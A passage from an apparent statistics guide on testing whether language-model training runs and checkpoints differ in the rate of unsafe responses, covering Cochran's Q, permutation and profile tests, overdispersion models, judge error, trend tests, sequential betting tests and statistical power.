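The null hypothesis is that every run has the same probability of failing on a given prompt, though that probability can differ between prompts (NAG software library manual, *g08alf (test_cochranq)*). If this holds and there are many prompts, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

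Suppose the five runs had answered the same 400 requests, with the same totals as before and this pattern:

| Runs that failed on the request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 366 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| $R_i(5-R_i)$ for each | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The denominator is 142, so $Q=20\times308/142=43.4$, about twice the ordinary statistic of 21.3. The totals haven't changed, but the chance variance of a run's count has fallen from 14.4 to 142/20, or 7.1, because some requests cause failures in nearly every run and most cause none. Subtracting this smaller variance raises the estimated standard deviation between runs slightly, to 2.1 points.

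Researchers already use Cochran's Q to compare refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) sent models 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts under five cues, some suggesting a test and others real use. It applied Cochran's Q across the five cues for each model and language, with Holm's correction. The orthodontic study *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* used Q to compare five language models on the same 100 items, then compared pairs of models with McNemar tests. The formula stays the same if the columns are training runs instead of cues or models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends an overall test before any claim about pairs. It also suggests reporting the statistic with and without the pairing, because the gap (here 43.4 against 21.3) indicates how much the structure of the test matters.

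A permutation test needs no large-sample approximation. For each prompt separately, the tester shuffles the five verdicts among the five runs, then adds up the new totals and computes $Q$ again. After 10,000 such shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with } Q \text{ at least as large as observed}}{10{,}001}$$

Shuffling each prompt's verdicts between runs doesn't change its number of failures, so a hard prompt stays hard in every shuffle. The test is valid if the verdicts on each prompt are exchangeable between runs under the null hypothesis.

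### Several responses to each prompt

If a tester draws 20 responses to each of 400 prompts, every run has 8,000 verdicts, but they carry far less information than 8,000 independent ones because responses to the same prompt tend to agree. Suppose each run has its own prompts and two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of a run's failure count is then $1+19\times0.5=10.5$ times what the chi-square test assumes. A test at the 5% level would find a significant difference between two runs with the same failure rate about 55% of the time.

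The remedy is to keep a run's responses to one prompt together and turn them into one number, the share that were unsafe. For two runs on the same prompts, let $d_i$ be the difference between their shares on prompt $i$. One can then compute

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

and compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used a formula of this form, due to Durkalski and colleagues, because each patient and relative in the study had answered several questions. With one response per prompt, every $d_i$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to McNemar's.

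This test also has a permutation version. Swapping the two runs' complete sets of responses to a prompt reverses the sign of $d_i$, so the tester can flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used 20,000 rounds of sign flips for one of its paired comparisons. With more than two runs, the tester shuffles the response sets among the runs within each prompt. The tester can also use the Friedman test, which ranks the runs on each prompt and checks whether some rank consistently higher. The same paper used it to compare 38 models on 100 prompts. With a single yes-or-no verdict per prompt, the Friedman test (corrected for ties) is the same as Cochran's Q.

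Prompts can also come in groups. In Chang and colleagues' study, 1,212 of the jailbreak prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, and a model vulnerable to one template may fail on all the prompts that use it. A tester who wants a conclusion about new templates should swap the run labels on all of a template's prompts together. For a regression, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* recommends one term for the group and another for the question within it. In the paper's first attempt at an example, omitting the question term lost most of the available precision.

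### Two runs with equal totals and different failures

Suppose two runs answer the same 400 prompts 20 times each. Run A always fails on prompts 1 to 40 and never on the others, and run B does the same on prompts 41 to 80. Each has 800 unsafe responses in 8,000, a failure rate of 10%. The ordinary chi-square statistic is 0, and so is the statistic based on $d_i$, because forty differences of $+1$ cancel forty of $-1$. Cochran's null hypothesis of equal probabilities on every prompt is false, since the runs differ completely on 80 prompts, but Q can't detect this because it only uses the totals.

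The information is in the denominator of the earlier formula. Adding up squared differences prevents them from cancelling:

$$D=\sum_i d_i^2=\sum_i(\hat p_{iA}-\hat p_{iB})^2$$

Here $\hat p_{iA}$ is the share of run A's responses to prompt $i$ that were unsafe, and $D$ is 80. To test whether the two per-prompt profiles are equal, the tester combines the 40 responses to each prompt, randomly assigns 20 to each run, and recomputes $D$. Each of the first 80 prompts has 20 safe and 20 unsafe responses, so random assignment usually gives both runs about ten of each. The shuffled values of $D$ average about 2. None of 10,000 shuffles will give a value close to 80, so the p-value is 1 in 10,001. For more than two runs, one can replace $d_i^2$ with the sum of squared deviations from the prompt's average.

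This shuffle can split up the sets of 20 that the previous test kept together because its null hypothesis is stricter. If both runs have the same probability of failure on a prompt, all 40 responses to it are exchangeable. Swapping whole sets allows the runs to differ on single prompts as long as neither tends to be worse. It therefore suits a developer who only needs the overall rate, while dealing out single responses suits one who is looking for weak points. With enough responses the profile test will detect even tiny differences, so it's worth reporting their size too, for example with the noise-corrected correlation that Chang and colleagues used, which is $-0.11$ here.

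The profile test doesn't work with one response per prompt, because the two runs would disagree on 80 prompts however their verdicts were swapped. A count of 80 isn't suspicious in itself, since two identical runs that fail 10% of the time on every prompt would disagree on 72 of them on average. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used three repetitions, makes a similar point about its own statistical model, in which a single repetition can't separate noise from effects specific to one combination of system, item and judge.

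Models that always pick the likeliest continuation are an exception, because differences between their answers can't come from random sampling. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model with about eight billion parameters to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. They later retrained it with three fresh seeds at each of four training-set sizes. The average error rates for the four sizes were between 3.97% and 4.07% on 1,000 items, but models that differed only in their seed gave different answers on 16 to 32 of the items. For models like these, a single difference in answers rules out equal profiles, so only the totals still need testing.

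In Hoque and Hossain's results, a larger training set lowered the error rate by 1.0 percentage point with the original seed, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The improvement disappeared with fresh seeds. The paired test's interval accounted for the choice of items but not the choice of seed, so it was evidence about two particular models and only weak evidence about the two training sets.

### Tests for extra variance

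Another group of tests starts from a statistical model in which the runs' true rates vary, and tests whether that variance is zero. Statisticians call variance beyond what a binomial distribution predicts overdispersion. Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived tests for several forms of it and showed that they are closely related to the ordinary variance test. His statistic for varying rates is

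$$Z=\frac{S-\sum_r n_r}{\sqrt{2\sum_r n_r(n_r-1)}},\qquad S=\sum_r\frac{(x_r-n_r\hat p)^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $n_r$ is the number of requests for run $r$. If there are many runs and they are homogeneous, $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Runs with longer tests get more weight than in the chi-square statistic. When all tests have the same length, $S$ is simply $n$ times $X^2$, so the two tests use the same evidence.

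For the invented data, $Z$ is 5.2, which under the normal approximation would mean a p-value of about one in ten million. The chi-square test gave three in ten thousand. The two differ because five runs are too few for the normal approximation. The developer can instead estimate the p-value by simulating many sets of five runs that all have a failure rate of 3.75% and finding the fraction of sets in which $Z$ is at least 5.2.

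The beta-binomial model goes further and describes the distribution of the rates. It assumes that each run's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$. The variance of a run's count is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_r)=n\mu(1-\mu)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same run. The earlier estimate of $\tau^2$ gives a $\rho$ of only 0.011, but with 400 requests per run, even that small correlation multiplies the variance by 5.3. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation between runs can depend noticeably on the method. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, gives about 1.5 points, while the simple subtraction gives 2.

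The likelihood-ratio test for overdispersion compares how well the model fits the data with and without $\rho$. The test statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood from including $\rho$, is 7.7 here. The usual chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0055, which is too large. That distribution assumes the estimate can fall on either side of the null value, which is zero here, but a variance can't be negative. With many homogeneous runs, the estimate is exactly zero about half the time, so the correct p-value is half the usual one, or 0.003. With only five such runs, the estimate is zero about 71% of the time, so even the halved value is too large. Simulating the null distribution also solves this problem.

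When all runs answer the same prompts, a mixed-effects logistic model can include both:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y_{ir}=1)}{\Pr(Y_{ir}=0)}=\beta+u_i+v_r,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2),\quad v_r\sim N(0,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2)$$

The term $u_i$ represents how hard prompt $i$ is to refuse, and $v_r$ represents how failure-prone run $r$ is. The null hypothesis is $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2=0$, which is again at the edge of the variance's allowed range. With several responses per prompt, you can add a term for each combination of run and prompt, whose variance measures how much the runs' profiles across prompts differ.

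*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy, recommends models of this kind. It applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and got more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simple averages gave. These statistical models require more assumptions than averaging does, though some of the assumptions can be checked against the data. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. In NIST's example, the language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more from question to question.

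A developer can also give every run its own fixed term instead of drawing $v_r$ from a distribution. This avoids testing a variance at the edge of its range, but it doesn't estimate how much future runs will vary. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) fitted such a model, with a fixed term for each language model and a random term for each item, but used it descriptively and relied on paired tests, including Cochran's Q, for comparisons.

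The uncertainty in a variance estimate can be easy to overlook. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that on some of the several AI agent benchmarks it analysed, the 95% interval for the variance between models included zero, which could not be seen from the point estimates. It recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse. Five runs are sparse data, so a Bayesian interval will depend noticeably on the prior, the distribution the analyst assumed for the variance beforehand. The paper also found that linear models of pass/fail results attribute too much of the variance to noise, which is a reason to prefer the logistic form.

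### Very rare failures

Suppose five runs answer the same 400 prompts and produce five failures, each on a different prompt, with four from run 4 and one from run 2. Cochran's Q is 12, and the chi-square approximation gives a p-value of 0.017. But there are only $5^5=3{,}125$ ways to distribute the five failures over the five runs, and 105 of them are at least this uneven. The exact p-value is therefore 105/3,125, or 0.034, about twice the approximate value.

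A rule of thumb may not catch this. IMSL's *QTEST*, another software manual page, recommends at least five prompts per run as a conservative minimum, which 400 prompts easily meet. But prompts on which all runs fail, or none do, have no effect on Q. Tate and Brown, in *Note on the Cochran Q test*, call failing to recognise this the most common mistake in secondary accounts of the test. Here, the runs differ on only five of the 400 prompts. NAG's rule counts only prompts on which the runs differ and requires more than five, so the developer's data would correctly fail it.

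If each run had its own requests, the developer could shuffle all 2,000 verdicts among the runs, which gives nearly the same answer, 0.033. If no run fails, shuffling changes nothing, and no test can show whether their failure rates differ. The developer then needs harder prompts, many more responses or a graded score for how harmful each response is. If there are some failures, the developer can also draw new responses to the few prompts that at least one run failed. The test should then use only the new responses, because the developer used the old ones to choose the prompts.

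### When the judge makes different errors on different runs

All these tests compare verdicts, and a judge that treats runs differently can create a difference where none exists. Let $s_r$ be the share of run $r$'s unsafe responses that the judge catches and $f_r$ the share of its safe responses that the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. The expected failure rate in the data is

$$f_r+(s_r-f_r)\,\theta_r$$

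If $s$ and $f$ are the same for all runs, judge errors multiply every true difference by $s-f$, which makes differences harder to detect but can't produce them. If the error rates vary between runs, they can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose all five runs really fail on 2.8% of requests, the average observed for the runs other than run 4. Suppose also that the judge's only errors are marking 5% of run 4's safe responses as unsafe, because run 4 has learned to repeat the request before refusing. Run 4's apparent failure rate would then be 7.7%, close to the 7.5% in the data.

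A longer test would only make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes a term for errors that a particular judge makes on a particular system, and notes that adding judges reduces this part of the error but adding items doesn't. A second judge helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of responses from every run without knowing which run produced them. People also disagree with each other. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors labelled responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, then settled their disagreements by discussion. In the invented example, the developer could start by reading the 30 responses from run 4 that the judge marked as unsafe. If the judge is the problem, roughly 19 of them will turn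 out to be harmless. Finding failures that the judge missed takes more work, because it means searching the 370 responses marked as safe.

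## How do you test whether grouping or order matters?

Tests of homogeneity shuffle single responses between runs. To test exchangeability, the developer shuffles whole runs or whole checkpoints, keeping each one's responses together. This can show whether a label such as the hardware, the software version or the position in training helps predict how often a model fails. The main difficulty is that developers usually have few models to shuffle, and collecting more responses from each one doesn't change that.

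### The permutation p-value

Let $Z=(Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)$ be the results of $n$ runs. Let $T$ be the statistic that the developer chose in advance to detect the suspected pattern. The permutation p-value introduced earlier is then

$$p=\frac{\text{number of orders }\sigma\text{ with }T(Z_\sigma)\ge T(Z)}{n!}$$

where $Z_\sigma$ is the same list of results in the order $\sigma$.

The test is valid for any statistic and any distribution of results. Suppose we know the $n$ values but not which run produced each one. If the runs are exchangeable, the actual order is equally likely to be any of the $n!$ orders. Rank these orders from the largest $T$ to the smallest. An order has a p-value of 5% or less only if it is in the top 5%, counting ties against it, so at most 5% of the orders qualify. The actual order is therefore one of them with probability at most 5%. This holds for any $n$ values, so it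 also holds overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues give essentially this proof.

With many runs there are too many orders to check, so the tester draws random shuffles and uses the same formula as for shuffles within prompts. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator to count the actual order. Suppose a tester draws 19 shuffles and none of them reaches the observed $T$. If the runs are exchangeable and there are no ties, this happens 5% of the time, which matches the formula's p-value of 0.05. Without the added 1, the p-value would be 0, so the tester would claim complete certainty that the runs are not exchangeable in 5% of the cases where they are. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, researchers commonly left out the 1 until Phipson and Smyth pointed out the problem in 2010.

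### Which labels are worth shuffling?

If a developer assigned the seeds arbitrarily and nothing else about the runs differs, the runs are exchangeable by design. Shuffling their labels then tests a hypothesis the developer already knows is true, so any rejection is a false alarm.

The test is useful when a label might carry information. In the earlier case, runs 4 and 5 of the invented example used a newer hardware cluster than the other three. The average failure rate is 2.5% on the old cluster and 5.625% on the new one, a difference of 3.125 percentage points. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five runs are labeled "new", and no other choice gives a difference as large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10, the smallest possible with this split, and the difference is still compatible with chance.

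The training log may give a reason to test one run in particular, such as a restart. The test statistic is then that run's failure rate, and the p-value is the share of all runs, including the run itself, that failed at least as often. If the developer restarted run 3, the p-value is 4 in 5. For run 4, the worst of the five, it would be 1 in 5, the lowest possible with five runs. Reaching 0.05 takes at least twenty runs. The reason for choosing the run has to come from the log, because a run chosen for having the highest failure rate will have the smallest p-value even if the runs are exchangeable.

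Shuffling individual responses gives a smaller p-value, but the p-value can be small even when the hardware has no effect. The old cluster's runs produced 30 unsafe responses out of 1,200 and the new cluster's runs 45 out of 800. Shuffling all 2,000 verdicts between the clusters gives a p-value of about 0.0003. But this shuffle tests homogeneity, which is false if run 4 is worse than the rest for a reason unrelated to hardware. Of the ten ways to assign two of these runs to the new cluster, five give a p-value below 0.05. So if the cluster had no effect and the developer had picked the two runs at random, shuffling responses would have produced a false positive half the time.

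### The smallest p-value that a design allows

The number of distinct arrangements sets a lower limit on the p-value. With three runs on each of two clusters, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1 in 20, or 0.05, which occurs when all three runs on one cluster do worse than all three on the other. A two-sided test also counts the reverse case, in which the other cluster does worse, so its p-value is at least 2 in 20, or 0.10.

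| Design | Arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 runs against 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 5 pairs of runs | 32 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs of runs | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

A developer gets the pairs in the table by training each seed twice, for example once with the old software and once with the new. If the software makes no difference, swapping any seed's two results leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Five seeds allow $2^5=32$ patterns of swaps. If all five seeds score worse with the new software, only the pattern in which all five score better is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32.

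Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, ran into this limit when they trained models on sensor records from people's homes with five seeds. They note that even perfect agreement among five seeds can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, and they based their conclusions on resampling instead. They repeatedly drew participants and seeds at random, with replacement, and recomputed the effect. In one comparison, the interval excluded zero when they averaged the seeds first but included it when they resampled the seeds as well, and they reported no effect. Resampling the seeds is better than ignoring the variation between them, but it adds no information beyond the five seeds. On average, it also understates the variance due to seeds by a fifth, because it treats the five observed values as the whole population.

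Mao and colleagues, who compared training conditions by swapping results within seeds, note that equal averages don't make a paired test valid. The two results in each pair must be exchangeable, or the differences must at least be independent and symmetric around zero. Suppose a software update lowers the failure rate by one percentage point for 90% of seeds and raises it by nine points for the other 10%. The average failure rate doesn't change, but with eight seeds there is a 43% chance that all eight improve, which gives a p-value of 0.008. The test correctly shows that the update matters, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the new software is safer on average, and might never have seen one of the runs that the update made much worse.

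Training logs contain many labels, and a developer who tests five of them (hardware, date, software version, data-loading settings and the engineer on duty) has five chances of a false alarm. With Holm's correction, the smallest p-value must be 0.01 or lower for any of the five results to count as significant. Comparing four runs with four others can't produce a p-value that low, whatever the results. Mao and colleagues corrected for 290 tests in one of their analyses, and they warn that the correction doesn't cover choices they made after looking at the data.

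### Runs that share a base model

When several post-training runs start from the same base model, the right way to shuffle the labels depends on whether they describe the base model or the individual run. Suppose a developer pretrains six base models, three with old software and three with new, and post-trains each twice. The pretraining software is a property of the base model, so both runs from a base model must get the same label in every shuffle. This allows 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, the same as with one run per base model.

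If the developer shuffles the twelve runs freely, as though they were unrelated, there are 924 arrangements and the p-value can be as low as 0.002. But suppose the pretraining software has no effect and, in the extreme case, both runs from a base model always have the same failure rate. Each of the 20 ways of dividing the base models is then equally likely. A free shuffle that compares the average ranks of the two groups gives a p-value below 0.05 for 4 of the 20, so the false-alarm rate is 20% instead of 5%.

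This concern is realistic, because among Chang and colleagues' 150 models, post-training runs from the same base model had almost the same per-prompt profile. The post-training seed accounted for a larger share of the differences in overall failure rates, so shuffling runs freely would exaggerate the evidence more in a test of profiles than in a test of those rates.

Now suppose the label belongs to post-training instead, and the developer post-trained every base model once with old software and once with new. The developer should swap the old and new labels only between the two runs of the same base model. Six base models give 64 arrangements. This restriction makes the test more sensitive, because a base model that fails unusually often contributes one run to each side, so its high failure rate cancels out of the comparison.

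Shuffling can't separate the effect of the cluster from the effect of the base model if every run on the old cluster started from base model A and every run on the new cluster started from base model B. Keeping each base model's runs together leaves only two possible arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. The developer needs either more base models or runs from each base model on both clusters.

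### Trend and autocorrelation

A checkpoint's label is its position in training, which is usually informative. Suppose a developer tests six successive checkpoints of one run on 400 fresh requests each, and the failure rates are 2.00%, 2.50%, 3.25%, 3.50%, 4.25% and 5.00%. The developer can test for an upward trend with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 here because the later checkpoint has the higher failure rate in all 15 pairs. Only one of the 720 possible orders gives $\tau = 1$, so the one-sided p-value is 1/720, or 0.0014. A two-sided test also counts a steady fall, so its p-value is 2/720.

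The p-value can be small even if the rise isn't perfect. If one of the 15 pairs were in the wrong order, the one-sided p-value would be 6 in 720, or 0.008. With two it would be 0.028, and with three, 0.068.

A trend test can miss patterns such as failure rates that rise and then fall. An autocorrelation test checks more generally whether neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores. Bartels's ratio test replaces the scores with their ranks and adds up the squared differences between neighbours. In the example of six rising scores, each of the five neighbouring pairs differs by one rank, so the sum is 5. Only the rising and falling orders have a sum that small, so the p-value is again 2 in 720.

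Suppose the six checkpoints had ranks 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. They show hardly any trend, with 9 of the 15 pairs in rising order and a one-sided p-value of 0.36. The squared differences between consecutive ranks add up to 17. Of the 720 possible orders, 58 have a sum of 17 or less, so the autocorrelation test gives a p-value of 0.08. This test picks up the smooth curve better than the trend test, but six checkpoints aren't enough to establish the curve.

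The same tests also work on results more complicated than a single rate. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, tested whether a well-known collection of handwritten digits was in random order. He scored how strange each image looked by comparing its distance to the nearest image of the same digit with its distance to the nearest image of a different digit. Bartels's test on these scores gave a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. A developer could score each checkpoint by how far its per-prompt profile is from the average profile. If the run drifts steadily, early and late checkpoints will be far from the average and middle ones close to it, so neighbours will have similar scores. The scoring rule must not depend on the checkpoints' order. Distance from the previous checkpoint would not work, because shuffling the checkpoints changes it.

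A rejection doesn't identify its cause. The failure rate may drift, meaning that further training tends to raise it, or it may wander, staying close to its previous value with no tendency to rise or fall. Suppose the rate is as likely to rise as to fall between one checkpoint and the next, independently of earlier changes. It will then rise steadily across six checkpoints with probability $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32, which is more than twenty times the probability under exchangeability. The p-value of 1 in 720 is thus strong evidence that the checkpoints aren't exchangeable but much weaker evidence of drift. Upward drift also makes neighbouring checkpoints similar, so the autocorrelation test will reject even if the noise around the trend is independent from one checkpoint to the next.

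Several runs can help distinguish drift caused by the training recipe from random wandering, which a single run can't do unless it is long enough to show the rate wandering back. If the recipe pushes the rate up, the rate should rise in most runs. If each run wanders separately, it should rise in about half of them. The developer can calculate one number per run, such as the last rate minus the first, and count how many are positive. If all five of five runs rise, the one-sided p-value is 0.03125 and the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, however many checkpoints each run has.

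### Betting on checkpoints as they arrive

A developer watching a training run may want to test after every new checkpoint and intervene as soon as something changes. Repeating a permutation test each time would produce too many false alarms, since each repetition is another chance to reject wrongly. Sequential tests avoid this by having an imaginary gambler bet against exchangeability. The gambler's total money measures the evidence against exchangeability, and the developer can check it at any time.

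To set up the bets, the developer turns each new failure rate $z_n$ into a conformal p-value:

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: z_i>z_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n: z_i=z_n\}}{n}$$

$\#$ means "the number of", and $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each checkpoint. If the fourth checkpoint has the highest rate so far, no earlier rate exceeds it and it ties only with itself, so $p_4=\theta_4/4$, which is between 0 and 0.25. If the checkpoints are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank among those seen so far, and the ranks of the earlier ones don't help predict it. The random number spreads each rank evenly over its share of the interval from 0 to 1. As Vovk explains, the p-values are therefore independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval.

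The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Before each checkpoint, the gambler chooses a betting function $f$, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and the stake is then multiplied by $f(p_n)$. If the p-values are uniform, the stake stays the same on average, whatever the gambler does. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality then limits how often a stake $S_n$ can become large:

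$$P(S_n\ge c\ \text{for some } n)\le \frac{1}{c}$$

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. The game is fair, so the average final stake can't exceed 1. The stake is never negative, so it can reach 20 in at most one case out of twenty. A developer who rejects exchangeability when the stake has grown twentyfold therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the run continues.

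Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes a simple family of betting functions, $f(p)=1+\epsilon(p-\tfrac12)$ with $\epsilon$ between $-1$ and 1. A gambler who expects failure rates to rise expects small p-values and chooses $\epsilon=-1$, which gives $f(p)=1.5-p$. A bolder gambler could bet everything on each new rate being the highest so far. The stake is then multiplied by $n$ if $p_n$ is at most $1/n$, and is lost otherwise. Here is what happens to both with the six rising failure rates, if every random number $\theta_n$ happens to be 0.5:

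| Checkpoint | Failure rate | $p_n$ | Cautious stake | Bold stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.50% | 0.250 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.25% | 0.167 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.50% | 0.125 | 2.29 | 24 |
| 5 | 4.25% | 0.100 | 3.21 | 120 |
| 6 | 5.00% | 0.083 | 4.55 | 720 |

The bold gambler passes 20 at the fourth checkpoint and ends with 720, which matches the trend test's p-value of 1 in 720. But this gambler would have lost everything if a single checkpoint had failed to set a new high, and sampling noise makes that likely even during a real rise. The cautious gambler can lose a bet and keep playing, but still has far less than 20 after six checkpoints and would need eleven to reach it if the rates kept rising.

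### Why the gambler must see less than everything

Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, cite earlier work by Ramdas and others showing that a gambler who sees all the data and bets on one observation at a time can't make money, even when the data are clearly not exchangeable. This is a reason to bet on ranks, though it may seem wasteful when the developer has the scores themselves.

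The reason is easiest to see with outcomes that are only 0 or 1, such as whether a checkpoint passes a release check. Suppose the gambler's stake is multiplied by $b_1$ after a 1 and by $b_0$ after a 0. Independent tosses of any coin are exchangeable, so the bet has to be fair for every possible probability $\theta$ of a 1:

$$\theta b_1+(1-\theta)b_0=1\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

Setting $\theta=1$ gives $b_1=1$, and setting $\theta=0$ gives $b_0=1$. The stake never moves.

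One way around this is to limit what the gambler sees. In the conformal method, the gambler sees only the earlier p-values and must choose each bet from them. A developer who bases the bets on the raw failure rates loses the protection against false alarms. Saha and Ramdas hide only the order within each new pair of results, and the gambler bets on which came first. Under exchangeability both orders are equally likely, whatever the failure rates are, so the bet is fair. The developer can check the stake only after each pair is complete.

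The other way is to play many games at once, each against a different version of the hypothesis. With pass-or-fail outcomes, there could be one game for each possible pass rate. The developer then counts only the smallest stake, because exchangeability is refuted only if every version of it is. Saha and Ramdas note that this method works only for outcomes with a few possible values, whereas theirs also works for continuous scores. They also prove that their gambler eventually becomes rich under a broad class of alternatives, and say that nobody has proved this for conformal betting.

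### How many checkpoints does it take?

Betting tests need more checkpoints than most developers save. The cautious bet can multiply the stake by at most 1.5 at each step, so it needs at least eight steps to reach 20, and the early p-values are rarely small enough to multiply the stake by close to 1.5. In practice, the gambler also doesn't know in advance which way the rate will move. The Simple Jumper method splits the stake equally between a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, then reallocates 1% of the money at each step. With steadily rising rates and every $\theta_n$ at 0.5, it needs fourteen checkpoints. Pairwise betting at most doubles the stake with each pair, and Saha and Ramdas don't bet on the first pair, so it needs at least twelve checkpoints.

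Detection takes longer on real data. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, ran the Simple Jumper on data from 1,000 white wines and then switched to red wines. They raised an alarm when the stake reached 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The median number of red wines before the alarm ranged from 29 to 720, depending on how they scored a wine's strangeness. An abrupt, complete change like this one, after a long stable period, is easier to detect than a slow drift in a safety score. For a run with twenty saved checkpoints, a single trend test at the end is usually better.

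Vovk and colleagues point out that the gambler also slowly loses money during a long stable period and has to win it back once a change begins. They therefore tried the CUSUM procedure, which compares how much money the gambler has now with the lowest earlier amount. CUSUM no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, only how soon one comes on average.

The choice of betting function determines which changes the test can detect. The Simple Jumper's capital grows when p-values are mostly small or mostly large. If a run becomes erratic, with failure rates that alternately set new highs and new lows, the p-values will be close to 0 and close to 1 about equally often, and the Simple Jumper may miss the change. For such cases, Hallberg Szabadváry proposes curved betting functions such as $1+\epsilon(6p^2-6p+1)$. With a positive $\epsilon$, this function increases the capital when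 p-values are near either end of the interval.

A developer could get 400 observations per checkpoint by betting on single responses instead of checkpoint scores. The null hypothesis would then be that responses from all checkpoints are exchangeable. Ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints would make that false, so a long enough test would raise an alarm even if the run was getting neither better nor worse.

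## If a test finds no difference, may the scores be pooled?

Suppose the developer in the invented example had stopped after three runs, with 8, 12 and 10 unsafe responses. The chi-square test for a shared failure rate gives $X^2=0.82$ and a p-value of 0.66. The developer might well pool the runs and report 30 unsafe responses in 1,200, or 2.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 3.5%. But runs 4 and 5 failed on 7.5% and 3.75% of their requests, and the average over all five runs was 3.75%. Even when the test finds no difference, three runs are too few to give much evidence that runs share a failure rate.

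### How often would three runs reveal a real difference?

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. It depends on how large the real difference is. Suppose a recipe's true failure rates average 3.75% with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1 percentage point, and the developer tests three runs on 400 requests each. As before, the finite test adds a sampling variance $s^2$ of 0.90 squared percentage points. The observed rates then have a variance of 1.90, about 2.1 times what chance alone would produce. Call this ratio $\lambda=1+\tau^2/s^2$. The chi-square statistic tends to be larger by the same factor. With three runs it has two degrees of freedom, and the power at significance level $\alpha$ has a simple form:

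$$\text{power}\approx\alpha^{1/\lambda}$$

This gives 24% at the 5% level and 52% at the 25% level. More runs help, but slowly:

| Runs of 400 requests | Power at the 5% level | Power at the 25% level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 52% |
| 5 | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 53% | 80% |
| 20 | 77% | 93% |

These figures treat both the true rates and the observed counts as normally distributed, use one sampling variance for every run, and ignore the uncertainty in the pooled rate. The counts are somewhat skewed because failures are so rare, so the exact power may differ a little. The calculation also assumes that every run gets its own requests and gives one response to each.

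A non-significant result is weak evidence that the runs are homogeneous. Three runs pass the 5% test 95% of the time if they are homogeneous and 76% of the time if they have a 1-point spread. If these two cases were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of homogeneity from 50% to 56%.

To reach 80% power at the 5% level, the developer would need about 4,500 requests for each of the three runs, or about 22 runs with 400 requests each. The second option takes fewer responses in total but requires training 19 more models.

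If the developer pools the 1,200 responses anyway, as if they came from one model, they will understate the variance of the mean by the same factor of 2.1. A nominal 95% interval would be too narrow, containing the recipe's average only about 82% of the time.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

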